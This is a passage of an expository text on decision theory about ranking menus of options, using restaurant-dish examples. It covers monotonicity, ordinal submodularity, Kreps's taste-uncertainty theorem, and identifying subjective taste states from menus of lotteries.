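| Any one dish | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two dishes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All three dishes | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The columns for the pessimist and the reluctant thinker give the same ranking, while the diner who knows her craving without effort gains from every added dish. Someone certain of her tastes might also share the pessimist's ranking because she values freedom and feels that fewer than three dishes give her no real choice.

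Even if we knew that effort was her motive, we could not infer from her ranking how much effort thinking takes her. Ergin and Sarver show this with an example, restated here with dishes. Steak gives the diner utility 5 when she is in the mood for steak, chicken gives her 5 when she is in the mood for chicken, and fish gives her 2 when she is in the mood for fish. A dish she is not in the mood for gives her 0. The effort of finding out whether she is in one particular mood lowers her utility by 3, and the effort of finding out exactly which mood she is in lowers it by 4. Raising these losses to 4 and 5 lowers the value of two menus but leaves her ranking unchanged.

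| Menu | Value with costs of 3 and 4 | Value with costs of 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken, fish} | 8 | 7 |
| {steak, chicken} | 7 | 6 |
| {steak, fish}, {chicken, fish}, {steak} or {chicken} | 5 | 5 |
| {fish} | 2 | 2 |

With the lower costs, for instance, she would choose from {steak, chicken} by checking whether she is in the mood for steak, which gives 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. From the full menu, she does better to find out her exact mood, which gives 5 + 5 + 2 − 4 = 8. Seven menus can be ranked in finitely many ways, but there are infinitely many possible costs, so different costs must sometimes give the same ranking.

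We can learn more from other choices. Suppose we offer this diner a menu with two options, steak or a coin toss between chicken and fish. With the lower costs, this menu is worth 5.5 to her, so she prefers it to steak alone. With the higher costs, the menu and steak alone are both worth 5 to her.

Ergin and Sarver also describe a sign that thinking takes effort. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will eat at a seafood restaurant or a steak restaurant. She can choose a dish for each before the toss, or wait for the result and choose only one. If working out what she wants takes effort, she will prefer to wait, so that she doesn't have to think about a meal she may never eat. What people finally order may also help tell the explanations apart. Gorno and Natenzon show that their pessimist and Ergin's reluctant thinker choose differently from the menu, although both accounts fit the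 same rankings of menus.

### The closest complete ranking

One response to the many pairs that monotonicity leaves unranked is to look for the complete ranking that adds as little to it as possible. Nishimura and Ok start from set inclusion, which ranks one menu above another only if the first contains the second, and ask which complete ranking is closest to it.

The answer depends on how we measure distance. Nishimura and Ok compare rankings by the choices they lead to. If only some restaurants are open tonight, each ranking gives a list of the open restaurants that no other open restaurant beats. Nishimura and Ok count the restaurants that appear on only one of the two lists. The distance between the two rankings is the sum of these counts over every possible collection of open restaurants.

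Under this distance, the cardinality ranking is closer to set inclusion than any other complete ranking. Pattanaik and Xu had reached the same ranking from axioms about freedom. Nishimura and Ok include the empty menu, but their proof also works without it.

The older and more common distance, which goes back to work by Kemeny, Snell and Bogart, counts disagreements pair by pair and gives a different answer. With just steak and chicken, set inclusion leaves open only how to rank {steak} and {chicken}. A tie means that {steak} is at least as good as {chicken} and that {chicken} is at least as good as {steak}. Set inclusion implies neither, so the tie counts as two disagreements. Ranking {steak} strictly above {chicken} adds only the first claim, so it counts as one disagreement and is closer to set inclusion.

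Under Nishimura and Ok's distance, a tie is closer to set inclusion than a strict ranking is. When only the two restaurants are open, set inclusion and a tie both allow either restaurant to be chosen, while a strict ranking rules one out.

With three dishes, 48 rankings are strictly monotonic and have no ties. Under the older distance, each has nine disagreements with set inclusion, one for each pair of sets that inclusion leaves unranked. The cardinality ranking has 15, because it ties six of those nine pairs and each tie counts as two disagreements. By this measure, the cardinality ranking is farther from set inclusion than any of the 48, which are all equally close to it.

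Nishimura and Ok argue that the older distance between rankings doesn't account for how rankings are used to make choices. If five restaurants are ranked from best to worst, swapping the top two changes the choice from eight different sets of restaurants, while swapping the bottom two changes it only when no others are available. The older distance treats the two swaps as equally large. This is a good reason to prefer Nishimura and Ok's distance for predicting choices. But their distance gives every set of restaurants the same importance, and a diner who only ever faces a few of those sets might care about different disagreements between rankings.

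They also say their result is not an argument for ranking menus by counting options in practice. Their distance treats all options alike, so it can't allow for a diner who loves steak and barely tolerates fish. Although counting is the closest complete ranking, it adds claims that set inclusion doesn't make, such as that {chicken, fish} is better than {steak}.

### Choices that could refute monotonicity

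Monotonicity concerns how the agent ranks menus, so the evidence has to come from her choices between menus. What she later orders can't refute it on its own. If she always orders steak, she may still have paid to have chicken on the menu, chosen a menu without it, or not cared whether it was there.

Prices make it hard to find evidence that someone prefers a smaller menu. A restaurant may charge $30 for a set meal and $40 for a choice of anything on the list, including the set meal. If the two options differ only in contents and price, a diner who takes the set meal shows only that being able to choose the other dishes is worth no more than $10 to her. She might well have chosen the whole list at the same price.

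| Prices | She takes the larger menu | She takes the smaller menu |
|---|---|---|
| The larger menu costs more | She strictly prefers the larger menu | The extra options are worth no more to her than the difference in price |
| Both cost the same | The larger menu is at least as good to her | The smaller menu is at least as good, so the two may tie |
| The smaller menu costs more | The larger menu may be better, equal or slightly worse | She strictly prefers the smaller menu, which violates monotonicity |

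Only the bottom right cell contains a violation. Larger menus usually cost more, so ordinary purchases mostly fall in the top row, where no choice can violate monotonicity. Even always taking the smaller menu at the same price doesn't show a violation, because a customer who is indifferent may pick either. A researcher can break the tie by adding a small payment to the larger menu, as Dean and McNeill did. If she still chooses the smaller menu, and does so too often for carelessness to explain it, she violates monotonicity.

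Savings accounts show the difference. If a locked account pays 4 per cent and an ordinary one pays 3, a saver who chooses the locked account may simply want the interest. If the rates are reversed, she is giving up interest to have fewer options. We would still have to check that the accounts are equally safe and that she isn't locking the money away to stop her relatives from asking for it.

If the agent's ranking is transitive, a complete test only needs to compare menus that differ by a single option, because we can build any larger menu from a smaller one it contains by adding options one at a time. With n options, there are n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) such pairs. For three dishes, that means checking nine pairs instead of all 12 nested pairs, and for ten dishes, 5,110 instead of 57,002.

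Choices between non-nested menus can also count against monotonicity, but only in combination. Suppose the diner pays a little extra to book {steak} instead of {chicken, fish}, and on another day pays a little extra to book {chicken} instead of {steak, fish}. Each booking alone is consistent with monotonicity. But if her ranking stayed the same between the two days, it can't be both monotonic and transitive, and we would need to see further choices to find out which condition she violates.

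## What uncertainty about tastes adds to monotonicity

A ranking of menus can be monotonic and still not be one that a person unsure of her tastes would have. The taste-uncertainty formula values a menu by the expected utility of its best option, and every ranking that fits the formula is monotonic. Such a ranking must also satisfy a second condition, which matters only when a menu ties with a larger menu that contains it. Kreps proved that any ranking that meets both conditions fits the formula when the number of options is finite.

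### Ordinal submodularity

The further condition is:

*Ordinal submodularity*: if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

If adding B to a menu A brings no gain, then adding B to any menu that contains A brings none either. This condition is called ordinal submodularity, a name that appears in work by Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*. Economists call a function submodular if an addition raises it by no more when the set is larger. The ordinal version depends only on whether there is a gain, not on its size.

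The diner who wanted steak on nine evenings in ten and chicken on the tenth gained nothing from adding fish to a menu that had both. If the restaurant also serves soup, fish still adds nothing. The same holds for any agent who fits the formula. If B adds nothing to A, then in every taste state with positive probability, some option in A is at least as good as everything in B. That option is still available after we add any further options C, so B still adds nothing.

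Nehring and Puppe state the condition in terms of single options and call it *contraction consistency*. It requires that if adding x improves a menu A, then adding x also improves every menu contained in A. The two conditions are equivalent given monotonicity and transitivity.

- Suppose ordinal submodularity holds, B lies inside A, and x does not improve B, so that B ∼ B ∪ {x}. Adding the rest of A to both sides gives A ∼ A ∪ {x}, so x does not improve A either.
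- Suppose contraction consistency holds and A ∼ A ∪ B. For each option x in B, monotonicity gives A ∪ B ≽ A ∪ {x} ≽ A, so x adds nothing to A. By contraction consistency, x adds nothing to any menu containing A. We can therefore add the contents of B to A ∪ C one at a time without any gain.

The diner who cares only about having the full menu of steak, chicken and fish has a monotonic ranking but violates the condition. For her, adding chicken to {steak} makes no difference, but adding it to {steak, fish} is an improvement.

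### Kreps's theorem

Suppose there are finitely many options. Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking of menus satisfies monotonicity and ordinal submodularity if and only if it fits the taste-uncertainty formula for some finite set of taste states, with some probabilities and utilities.

We have already seen that the formula implies both conditions. For the other direction, we build the taste states out of the ranking itself.

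1. Recall that A dominates B if adding B to A brings no gain. Let f(A) be the menu of all options x such that A ∼ A ∪ {x}. Adding these options to A one at a time never brings a gain, by ordinal submodularity, so A ∼ f(A). This makes f(A) the largest menu that A dominates.
2. Call a menu *closed* if every option outside it would improve it. The menu f(A) is closed. If some x outside it brought no gain, we would have A ∼ f(A) ∪ {x} ≽ A ∪ {x} ≽ A, and x would already be in f(A).
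3. A closed menu that contains A also contains f(A). Each option in f(A) adds nothing to A, so it adds nothing to a larger menu, and a closed menu has no room for an outside option that adds nothing.
4. Create one taste state for each closed menu M, and give it a negative weight k(M). In that state every option in M has utility k(M) and every option outside M has utility 0. The best option in A is then worth k(M) if A lies inside M, and 0 otherwise.
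5. Treat the states as equally likely and add up. The value of A is the sum of k(M) over all closed menus M that contain A. By step 3, A and f(A) get the same value, as they should, since they tie.

We now choose weights that put the closed menus in the right order. The full menu, which is always closed, gets a weight of −1. We then go down the ranking one level at a time, where a level consists of closed menus that tie. When we reach a closed menu M, every larger closed menu already has a weight, because it is strictly better than M. For each M on the level, we add up the weights of the larger closed menus. We then pick one value for the whole level that is lower than all earlier values and all of these sums. The weight of M is this value minus the sum for M, so the weight is negative.

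Suppose the ranking is {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} ≻ {chicken}. All three menus are closed. The full menu gets a weight of −1 and a value of −1. {steak} lies inside the full menu, so a weight of −1 brings its value to −2. {chicken} also lies inside the full menu, but its value must be below −2, so we give it a weight of −2, which brings its value to −3.

| Menu | Best utility in the state for {steak, chicken} | Best utility in the state for {steak} | Best utility in the state for {chicken} | Value |
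|---|---|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken} | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| {steak} | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| {chicken} | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The state for the full menu gives both dishes the same utility, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In the state for {steak}, she would rather have chicken. In the state for {chicken}, she would rather have steak, and the difference in utility is twice as large. If we drop the first state and rescale, she wants steak with probability 2/3 and chicken with probability 1/3, and gets a utility of 1 from the dish she wants and 0 from the other. The full menu is then worth 1, {steak} is worth 2/3 and {chicken} is worth 1/3.

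With more dishes the construction is less economical. The diner who might want steak or chicken, and finds fish tolerable in either mood, ranks her menus as follows:

{steak, chicken, fish} ∼ {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak, fish} ≻ {steak} ≻ {chicken, fish} ≻ {fish} ≻ {chicken}.

Only {steak, chicken} is not closed, since fish adds nothing to it. We give weights to the other six.

| Closed menu | Sum of the weights of larger closed menus | Weight | Value |
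|---|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken, fish} | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| {steak, fish} | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| {steak} | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| {chicken, fish} | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| {fish} | −5 | −1 | −6 |
| {chicken} | −4 | −3 | −7 |

The menu {steak, chicken} lies inside only one closed menu, the full one, so its value is −1 and it ties with the full menu. The construction reproduces her ranking exactly, but it uses six taste states, and we know she has only two moods. The theorem guarantees that some set of taste states fits the agent's ranking, but its proof doesn't show that these are the agent's actual taste states.

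We can also use closed menus to count how many rankings the condition excludes. Three dishes allow 45 collections of closed menus. A ranking that satisfies both conditions consists of one of these collections and an ordering of it that puts larger menus strictly higher. Adding up the possible orderings for all 45 collections gives 591 rankings. So of the 892 monotonic rankings of the diner's seven menus, about two thirds can come from uncertain tastes and 301 cannot.

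### Strictly monotonic rankings

Every strictly monotonic ranking satisfies ordinal submodularity. If A ∼ A ∪ B, then B must be a subset of A, because strict monotonicity would make A ∪ B strictly better if B contained anything that A lacked. A ∪ C and A ∪ B ∪ C are therefore the same menu, so they tie.

Kreps's theorem therefore applies to every strictly monotonic ranking of finitely many options, whatever the agent's reasons for it. If no two menus tie, an agent who cares only about her final choice but is unsure of her tastes need not satisfy more than monotonicity. She can have any of the 48 monotonic rankings of the diner's menus without ties, or any of the 175 strictly monotonic rankings that do have ties, but only between non-nested menus. The extra condition excludes a ranking only if adding options to one menu brings no gain but adding the same options to a larger menu that contains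 it does.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes to find the value of freedom in an agent's ranking of menus. The cardinality ranking is strictly monotonic, and so are both of the lexicographic rules that combine the best meal with the number of dishes. Uncertainty about tastes can explain them all. Take the rule that compares best dishes first and counts dishes only to break ties, for a diner who prefers steak to chicken and chicken to fish. Someone might adopt this rule because she always orders steak but likes having a choice. Another diner could arrive at the same ranking with these three moods:

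| Mood | Probability | Steak | Chicken | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants steak | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wants chicken | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants fish | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

She values the full menu at 1, each of the two pairs with steak at 0.9, steak alone at 0.8, chicken and fish together at 0.36, chicken alone at 0.26 and fish alone at 0.18. The lexicographic rule ranks the menus the same way, so we could tell the two diners apart only by what they go on to choose from a menu.

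Jones and Sugden's account of significant options is not strictly monotonic, but it has the same feature. If a reasonable person would like an option best on a long menu, they would also like it best on any shorter menu that includes it. The account's two principles therefore imply contraction consistency, and any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies them fits Kreps's formula.

Nehring and Puppe welcome this. On their reading, the preferences in Kreps's theorem may be different points of view from which the agent evaluates the options, all of which she holds at once, rather than tastes she might turn out to have. Someone may enjoy the fantasy of doing many things while knowing that she won't do them. The preferences may also be those that are reasonable, as they are for Jones and Sugden.

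Nehring and Puppe also propose a way to tell reasonable preferences from probable ones. If two preferences are reasonable, they argue, a compromise between them should be reasonable too. The same need not hold for the tastes an agent might have. A diner may know that she will want either steak or chicken tonight and will not be indifferent between them. They call a set of preferences *closed under compromise* if we can represent its members by utility functions whose weighted averages all represent preferences in the set.

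This requirement has observable consequences. Suppose exactly one of steak, chicken and fish will upset the diner's stomach tonight, she doesn't know which, and the other two will be equally good. A menu with any two of the dishes is then as good for her as the full menu, and better than a menu with only one. Her possible tastes include one where steak and chicken are equally good and fish is bad, and another where steak and fish are equally good and chicken is bad. A compromise between these two makes steak the single best dish. If that compromise were also one of her possible tastes, taking steak off the full menu would be a loss, but she is just as well off with chicken and fish. Her ranking of menus is therefore consistent with uncertain tastes, but no set of preferences closed under compromise can produce it.

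In general, Nehring and Puppe show that such a set exists exactly when, if removing x alone from a menu does no harm and removing y alone does no harm, removing both does no harm either, except where x and y are equally good from every point of view. This diner's ranking fails the condition, because removing any one dish does no harm but removing two does. Only a failure helps decide between the two interpretations, since a ranking that passes is compatible with either. Every strictly monotonic ranking passes trivially, because removing any option from a menu does harm.

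### Adding up over taste states

With finitely many options, Kreps's assumption that the agent adds up utilities over states excludes no preferences that the weaker assumption allows. The sum looks more restrictive because she might combine the utilities in another way, for example by caring especially about having something good in two particular moods at once.

To see why, suppose only that a menu becomes strictly better whenever its best option improves in some state and gets worse in none. Such a ranking is monotonic, because adding options never lowers the best utility in any state. It also satisfies ordinal submodularity, because if adding B to A makes the menu no better, then B does not raise the best utility in any state, and it still won't after we add C. Kreps's theorem then gives an additive formula for the same ranking. The argument does not apply to Gorno and Natenzon's pessimist,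 who looks only at her worst state, so an improvement in another state may not make a menu better for her.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example of how the additive formula can hide the way an agent really combines her states. In each of three taste states, a different dish has a utility of 2 and the other two have a utility of 1. The agent multiplies the best utilities for the first two states and adds the best utility for the third. No change of scale turns this rule into a sum over the same three tastes. But a sum gives the same ranking over three new states in which steak has utilities of 3, 0 and 4, chicken has 0, 3 and 4, and fish has 1, 1 and 5.

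| Menu | Best utilities in the original states | First × second + third | Sum over the new states |
|---|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken, fish} | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 11 |
| {steak, chicken} | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 10 |
| {steak, fish} | 2, 1, 2 | 4 | 9 |
| {chicken, fish} | 1, 2, 2 | 4 | 9 |
| {steak} | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 7 |
| {chicken} | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 7 |
| {fish} | 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 7 |

So an observer who sees only the ranking cannot find out whether this agent adds or multiplies.

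Kreps gave an example to show that the equivalence can break down with infinitely many options. Here is another. A steakhouse can serve a soup, a one-kilo steak, and steaks of 500 grams, 750 grams, 875 grams and so on, each halving the remaining distance to a kilo. The diner ranks menus by their largest steak and uses soup only to break ties. Two taste states are enough to describe her ranking, provided the first takes priority over the second. She wants the largest steak in the first and soup in the second. Her ranking satisfies monotonicity and ordinal submodularity, and we can even represent it by assigning a number to each menu.

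Those numbers cannot be sums or averages over taste states, however many states we allow. Suppose they were, and let d be the amount that soup adds to the one-kilo steak. She always prefers to have soup as well, so d is positive.

1. Soup also adds d to a menu with the one-kilo steak and a smaller steak, because the smaller one makes no difference.
2. In each state, soup helps at least as much when the one-kilo steak is missing. It therefore adds at least d to each smaller steak on its own.
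3. The 500-gram steak with soup ranks below the 750-gram steak alone, which with soup ranks below the 875-gram steak alone, and so on. These gains do not overlap, and all of them lie between the value of the 500-gram steak and the value of the one-kilo steak.

Infinitely many separate gains of at least d cannot fit into a finite gap, so the restriction to adding rules out some preferences when there are infinitely many steaks. With only a thousand steaks, we could choose weights that spread the values out far enough.

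### Many sets of taste states fit one ranking

Even when the formula fits, we cannot infer from the ranking which tastes the agent expects to have. For the cardinality ranking of three options, Dekel and colleagues give two sets of taste states that both fit the ranking but have no preference in common.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
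| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding over states 1 to 3 gives every single dish a value of 4, every pair 5 and the full menu 6. Adding over states 4 to 6 gives 3, 5 and 6, and adding over all six states gives 7, 10 and 12. All three sums produce the cardinality ranking, even though the diner has a favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes in states 1 to 3, but is never indifferent in states 4 to 6.

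Dekel and colleagues draw several unwelcome conclusions from this. It is hard to say that the agent acts as if she had a particular view of the future when quite different views would fit her preferences equally well. We cannot identify the probabilities of her tastes before we know what the tastes are. We also cannot measure how uncertain she is by counting her taste states, because two diners could rank every menu the same way even if one has three states and the other has those three plus three more.

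The problem is worse if some tastes count against a menu, as a craving does in the theory of temptation. In another of their examples, again restated with dishes, the ranking is

{steak, chicken} ≻ {steak, chicken, fish} ≻ {steak, fish} ≻ {steak} ≻ {chicken} ≻ {chicken, fish} ≻ {fish}.

This diner sometimes wants fish off the menu. Either of the following sets of weights gives her ranking when we multiply the best utility in each state by its weight and add the results.

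| Taste state | Steak | Chicken | Fish | Weight in one account | Weight in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | not used |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | not used |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | not used | 3 |

State 1, in which she likes fish best and steak least, has a positive weight in one account and a negative weight in the other. So we can't tell from her ranking whether she is glad to be able to satisfy that taste or would rather be unable to. Dekel and colleagues avoid these problems by asking agents to rank menus of lotteries.

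The smallest number of taste states needed is easier to determine, and Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show how to find it from the closed menus. Their result applies when the agent may combine her states in any strictly increasing way, not just by adding.

1. List the closed menus, and cross out each one that is the overlap of other closed menus.
2. Among those left, find the largest group in which no menu contains another. The size of this group is the smallest possible number of states.

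For the diner whose ranking needed six states in the proof, we cross out {fish} because it is the overlap of {steak, fish} and {chicken, fish}. That leaves {steak}, {steak, fish}, {chicken}, {chicken, fish} and the full menu. Among any three of these, one contains another, but neither {steak} nor {chicken} contains the other, so she needs two moods. We can also recover the two moods we gave her at the start. {steak} lies inside {steak, fish}, which lies inside the full menu, and this sequence corresponds to the mood in which steak is worst, fish is better and chicken is best. The sequence that starts from {chicken} corresponds to the mood in which she wants steak most.

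This recovery is partly luck, because the cardinality ranking needs at least three states and two different sets of three suffice. For any strictly monotonic ranking of menus drawn from n options, the minimum is n, because every menu is closed and removing those that are intersections of other menus leaves only the full menu and the n menus that lack one option. Adding up over states can require more states than the minimum, but Kreps's proof shows that it never requires more than one for each closed menu.

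Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique also show that if we allow negative weights freely, any complete and transitive ranking of menus, monotonic or not, can be written as a sum over at most 2(2ⁿ − 1) taste states, where n is the number of dishes. For three dishes the limit is 14, but their construction uses only half of these, since each menu needs either a state that counts in favour or one that counts against, but not both. The diner who values only the full menu can have three states that count in favour, in each of which she wants one particular dish, and three that count against, in each of which she is happy with anything except one particular dish. With utilities of 0 and 1, a single dish scores 1 − 2 = −1, a pair 2 − 3 = −1, and the full menu 3 − 3 = 0. Taste states alone therefore exclude no complete and transitive ranking. Kreps's formula excludes some because it also assumes that the agent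 is always glad to satisfy whatever taste she turns out to have.

### Options that gain value only in company

Ordinal submodularity seems to fail when one option is worth having only alongside another, because an option that adds nothing to a smaller set can then add value to a larger one. Suppose a student choosing a university would consider law or classics, and classics requires both Latin and Greek. Adding Greek to a university that offers only law does nothing for her, but adding it to one that offers law and Latin lets her study classics.

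This example wrongly treats courses as options. The student chooses exactly one degree, so her options are degrees. A university that adds Greek to law offers degrees in law and in Greek. At a university that also teaches Latin, adding Greek brings two new degrees, one in Greek and one in classics. The student gains from the classics degree, which the first university doesn't offer. Unlike labelling every meal with its menu, redescribing the options as degrees doesn't protect the condition from all evidence, because the prospectus lists the degrees and we can identify the options without looking at how she ranks universities.

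A diner who wants a full range is harder to dismiss. She feels that a restaurant offers a real choice only if it serves meat, poultry and fish, and that a restaurant with two of the three is no better than one with a single dish. Her options are single meals, correctly described. Nehring and Puppe's argument seems to rule out her preference. They say that a larger menu has all the diversity of any smaller menu it contains, so an option that adds diversity to the larger menu must also add diversity to the smaller one.

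The argument is sound if a menu's diversity is just what its options contribute one by one. If chicken adds something that {steak, fish} lacks, then {steak} lacks it too. But the full range is a property of the three dishes together, so adding chicken provides it only when steak and fish are already on the menu. Someone who thinks of freedom in this way can accept monotonicity but has no reason to accept ordinal submodularity. Kreps's formula cannot explain her ranking by uncertainty about tastes, so in this case valuing freedom does lead to a different kind of ranking.

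The condition can also fail for a diner who really is unsure of her tastes and cares only about her meal and the effort of choosing it. The reluctant thinker, the kind of agent Ergin and Sarver study, is an example. She has three equally likely cravings and works out what she wants only when the menu has all three dishes, so chicken adds nothing to {steak} but adds 0.5 to {steak, fish}.

A defender of ordinal submodularity can reply that it describes people who learn their tastes without effort. Nehring and Puppe explicitly set aside the effort of deciding, along with weakness of will. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of flexibility, but it means that uncertainty about tastes alone does not imply ordinal submodularity. The condition follows if the agent also learns her taste without effort before she chooses, and if an improvement in any state that might occur is an improvement overall.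 The reluctant thinker fails the first assumption because learning her taste takes effort, and the pessimist fails the second because she ignores improvements outside her worst state.

A violation is therefore more informative than conformity. Suppose a diner will not pay a penny to add chicken to a menu of steak, but pays a dollar to add it to a menu of steak and fish. If her tastes have not changed between the two offers, she is not valuing the menus by averaging over future moods that she will discover without effort or expense.

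## Menus of lotteries and the identification of future tastes

If we know only how a diner ranks plain menus, we often can't tell which tastes she expects to have, or even whether she would be glad to satisfy them. Dekel and colleagues can infer more by allowing lotteries on the menu. One option might be steak for certain and another a coin toss between chicken and fish. The diner still chooses one option in the evening, before the coin is tossed.

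Their example uses the two sets of taste states, 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, that both fit the cardinality ranking of steak, chicken and fish. The utilities are now expected utilities, so the utility of a coin toss between two dishes is the average of their utilities.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken or fish, by coin toss | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
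| Steak or chicken, by coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Adding up the best utilities over states 1 to 3 gives 5 for both the menu of the first two options and the menu of all three, so the third option is useless if those states describe her possible tastes. Over states 4 to 6, the shorter menu is worth 4.5 and the longer one 5. The difference comes from state 5, in which she likes chicken best and fish least. On the shorter menu she can't have a chance of chicken without also risking fish, but the third option gives her one. If she would pay for the third option, we can rule out states 1 to 3 as the set of her possible tastes.

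### Independence and the additive theorem

To state the general result, we need a way to mix menus. The mixture λA + (1 − λ)B contains every lottery that gives one option from A with probability λ and one option from B otherwise. For example, the half-and-half mixture of {steak, chicken} and {fish} has two options, a coin toss between steak and fish and a coin toss between chicken and fish. Choosing from it means deciding before the toss whether to eat steak or chicken if the coin lands heads, knowing that tails means fish.

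Besides completeness and transitivity, Dekel and colleagues use two main conditions:

- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then λA + (1 − λ)C ≻ λB + (1 − λ)C for every menu C and every λ above 0 and up to 1.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B, then every menu close enough to A is still better than B, and A is still better than every menu close enough to B. (Two menus are close if each lottery in either one is close to some lottery in the other.)

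They defend independence in two steps. Suppose first that a coin decides which menu the diner gets, and that she chooses from it only after seeing the coin land. If she prefers A to B, she should prefer "A if heads, C if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails", because the two differ only when the coin lands heads. The second step replaces the coin toss with the mixed menu, from which she must choose before the coin lands. This change makes no difference to her if her choices in the evening will satisfy expected utility theory and she doesn't care when she learns how the coin landed.

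The additive theorem values a menu of lotteries by

V(A) = Σₛ w(s) · max { U(p, s) : p in A },

where U(p, s) is the expected utility of lottery p in taste state s and w(s) is a weight. With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. A complete and transitive ranking that is not indifferent among all menus satisfies continuity, independence and monotonicity if and only if it fits this formula with no negative weights.

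In outline, the proof uses independence to find a value function that gives a mixture of menus the average of their values. We then list the highest utility that a menu offers for each possible expected-utility taste. Mixing two menus averages their lists, so a menu's value must be a linear function of its list, which means a weighted sum or integral. Adding options to a menu never lowers any number on its list. Monotonicity therefore implies that the value never falls when a number on the list rises, so no weight is negative.

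Kreps had to assume ordinal submodularity separately, but it now follows from independence and monotonicity. The condition is that if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for any C.

1. Mixing both sides of the strict preference half and half with A gives ½A + ½(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≻ ½A + ½(A ∪ C).
2. Mixing both sides of the tie half and half with A ∪ C gives ½A + ½(A ∪ C) ∼ ½(A ∪ B) + ½(A ∪ C), since independence and continuity together preserve ties.
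3. By transitivity, ½A + ½(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≻ ½(A ∪ B) + ½(A ∪ C). But every lottery in the first of these menus is also in the second, so this contradicts monotonicity.

The original paper also claimed that the formula holds without monotonicity if we allow negative weights. In a 2007 correction, Dekel and colleagues, now joined by Todd Sarver, explained that this requires a stronger continuity condition. Under that condition, the values of two menus can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the menus.

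Their counterexample has one reference taste and an infinite sequence of tastes that converge to it. For each taste in the sequence, the agent takes the best utility a menu offers under that taste, subtracts the best utility it offers under the reference taste, and adds up the differences. The differences shrink fast enough for the total to be finite, and the ranking of menus by this total satisfies all the original conditions. But writing the total in the form of the theorem would require an infinite negative weight on the reference taste. The problem can't arise if the ranking is monotonic or the number of taste states is finite, so the theorem for monotonic rankings needed no new condition.

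### Positive and negative tastes

A negative weight on a taste means that the diner would rather not be able to satisfy it. On plain menus, two accounts of the same ranking gave different signs to the weight on the taste that ranks fish highest and steak lowest (state 1 below). Menus of lotteries can distinguish between the two accounts.

Suppose each option is a draw from three tickets. The table gives the total utility of the tickets, which is three times the expected utility of the draw.

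| Tickets | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One steak, two fish | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One steak, two chicken | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| One chicken, two fish | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight in the first account | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1 | not used |
| Weight in the second account | −1 | 6 | not used | not used | 3 |

Adding the third draw to the other two raises the best total in state 1 from 4 to 5 and changes nothing in any other state. The menu's value rises from 12 to 14 in the first account and falls from 14 to 13 in the second. So we can find out whether she welcomes this taste by asking whether she wants the third draw on the menu.

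With finitely many tastes, we can always find two menus whose best utility differs for only one taste. For each taste, we choose a utility level and exclude every lottery that exceeds it. If we choose the levels well, each restriction excludes some lotteries that no other restriction does. The remaining lotteries form the smaller menu. Dropping one taste's restriction gives the larger menu, which has a higher best utility for that taste and the same best utility for all the others. That taste has a positive weight if the diner prefers the larger menu and a negative weight if she prefers the smaller one.

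Under independence, each taste counts in the same direction on every menu. Monotonicity therefore means exactly that the diner is glad to be able to satisfy every taste she might have, and violations of it show which tastes she would rather not be able to act on.

### What is unique and what is not

The ranking determines the set of tastes and the sign of each weight, but not how probable the tastes are. Suppose the diner will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, and gets a utility of 1 from the dish she wants and 0 from the other. A second diner is equally likely to want either dish and also gets 0 from the one she doesn't want, but she gets 1.8 from steak when she wants it and only 0.2 from chicken when she wants it. Since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the two diners agree on the value of every menu of lotteries.

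Ahn and Sarver state that when there are finitely many tastes and all of them count positively, only two kinds of change to the utilities and probabilities leave the preference over menus the same. We can add any constant to the utilities in a state. We can also multiply the utilities in each state by any positive number, which can differ between states, provided we divide the state's probability by the same number and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one.

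This limits what we can learn by comparing two people. Suppose that whenever one diner strictly gains from adding options to a menu, a second diner does too. Dekel and colleagues show that the tastes the second diner is sometimes glad to satisfy then include all those the first is sometimes glad to satisfy. But someone who wants chicken once a year can have the same set of tastes as someone who wants it every other night.

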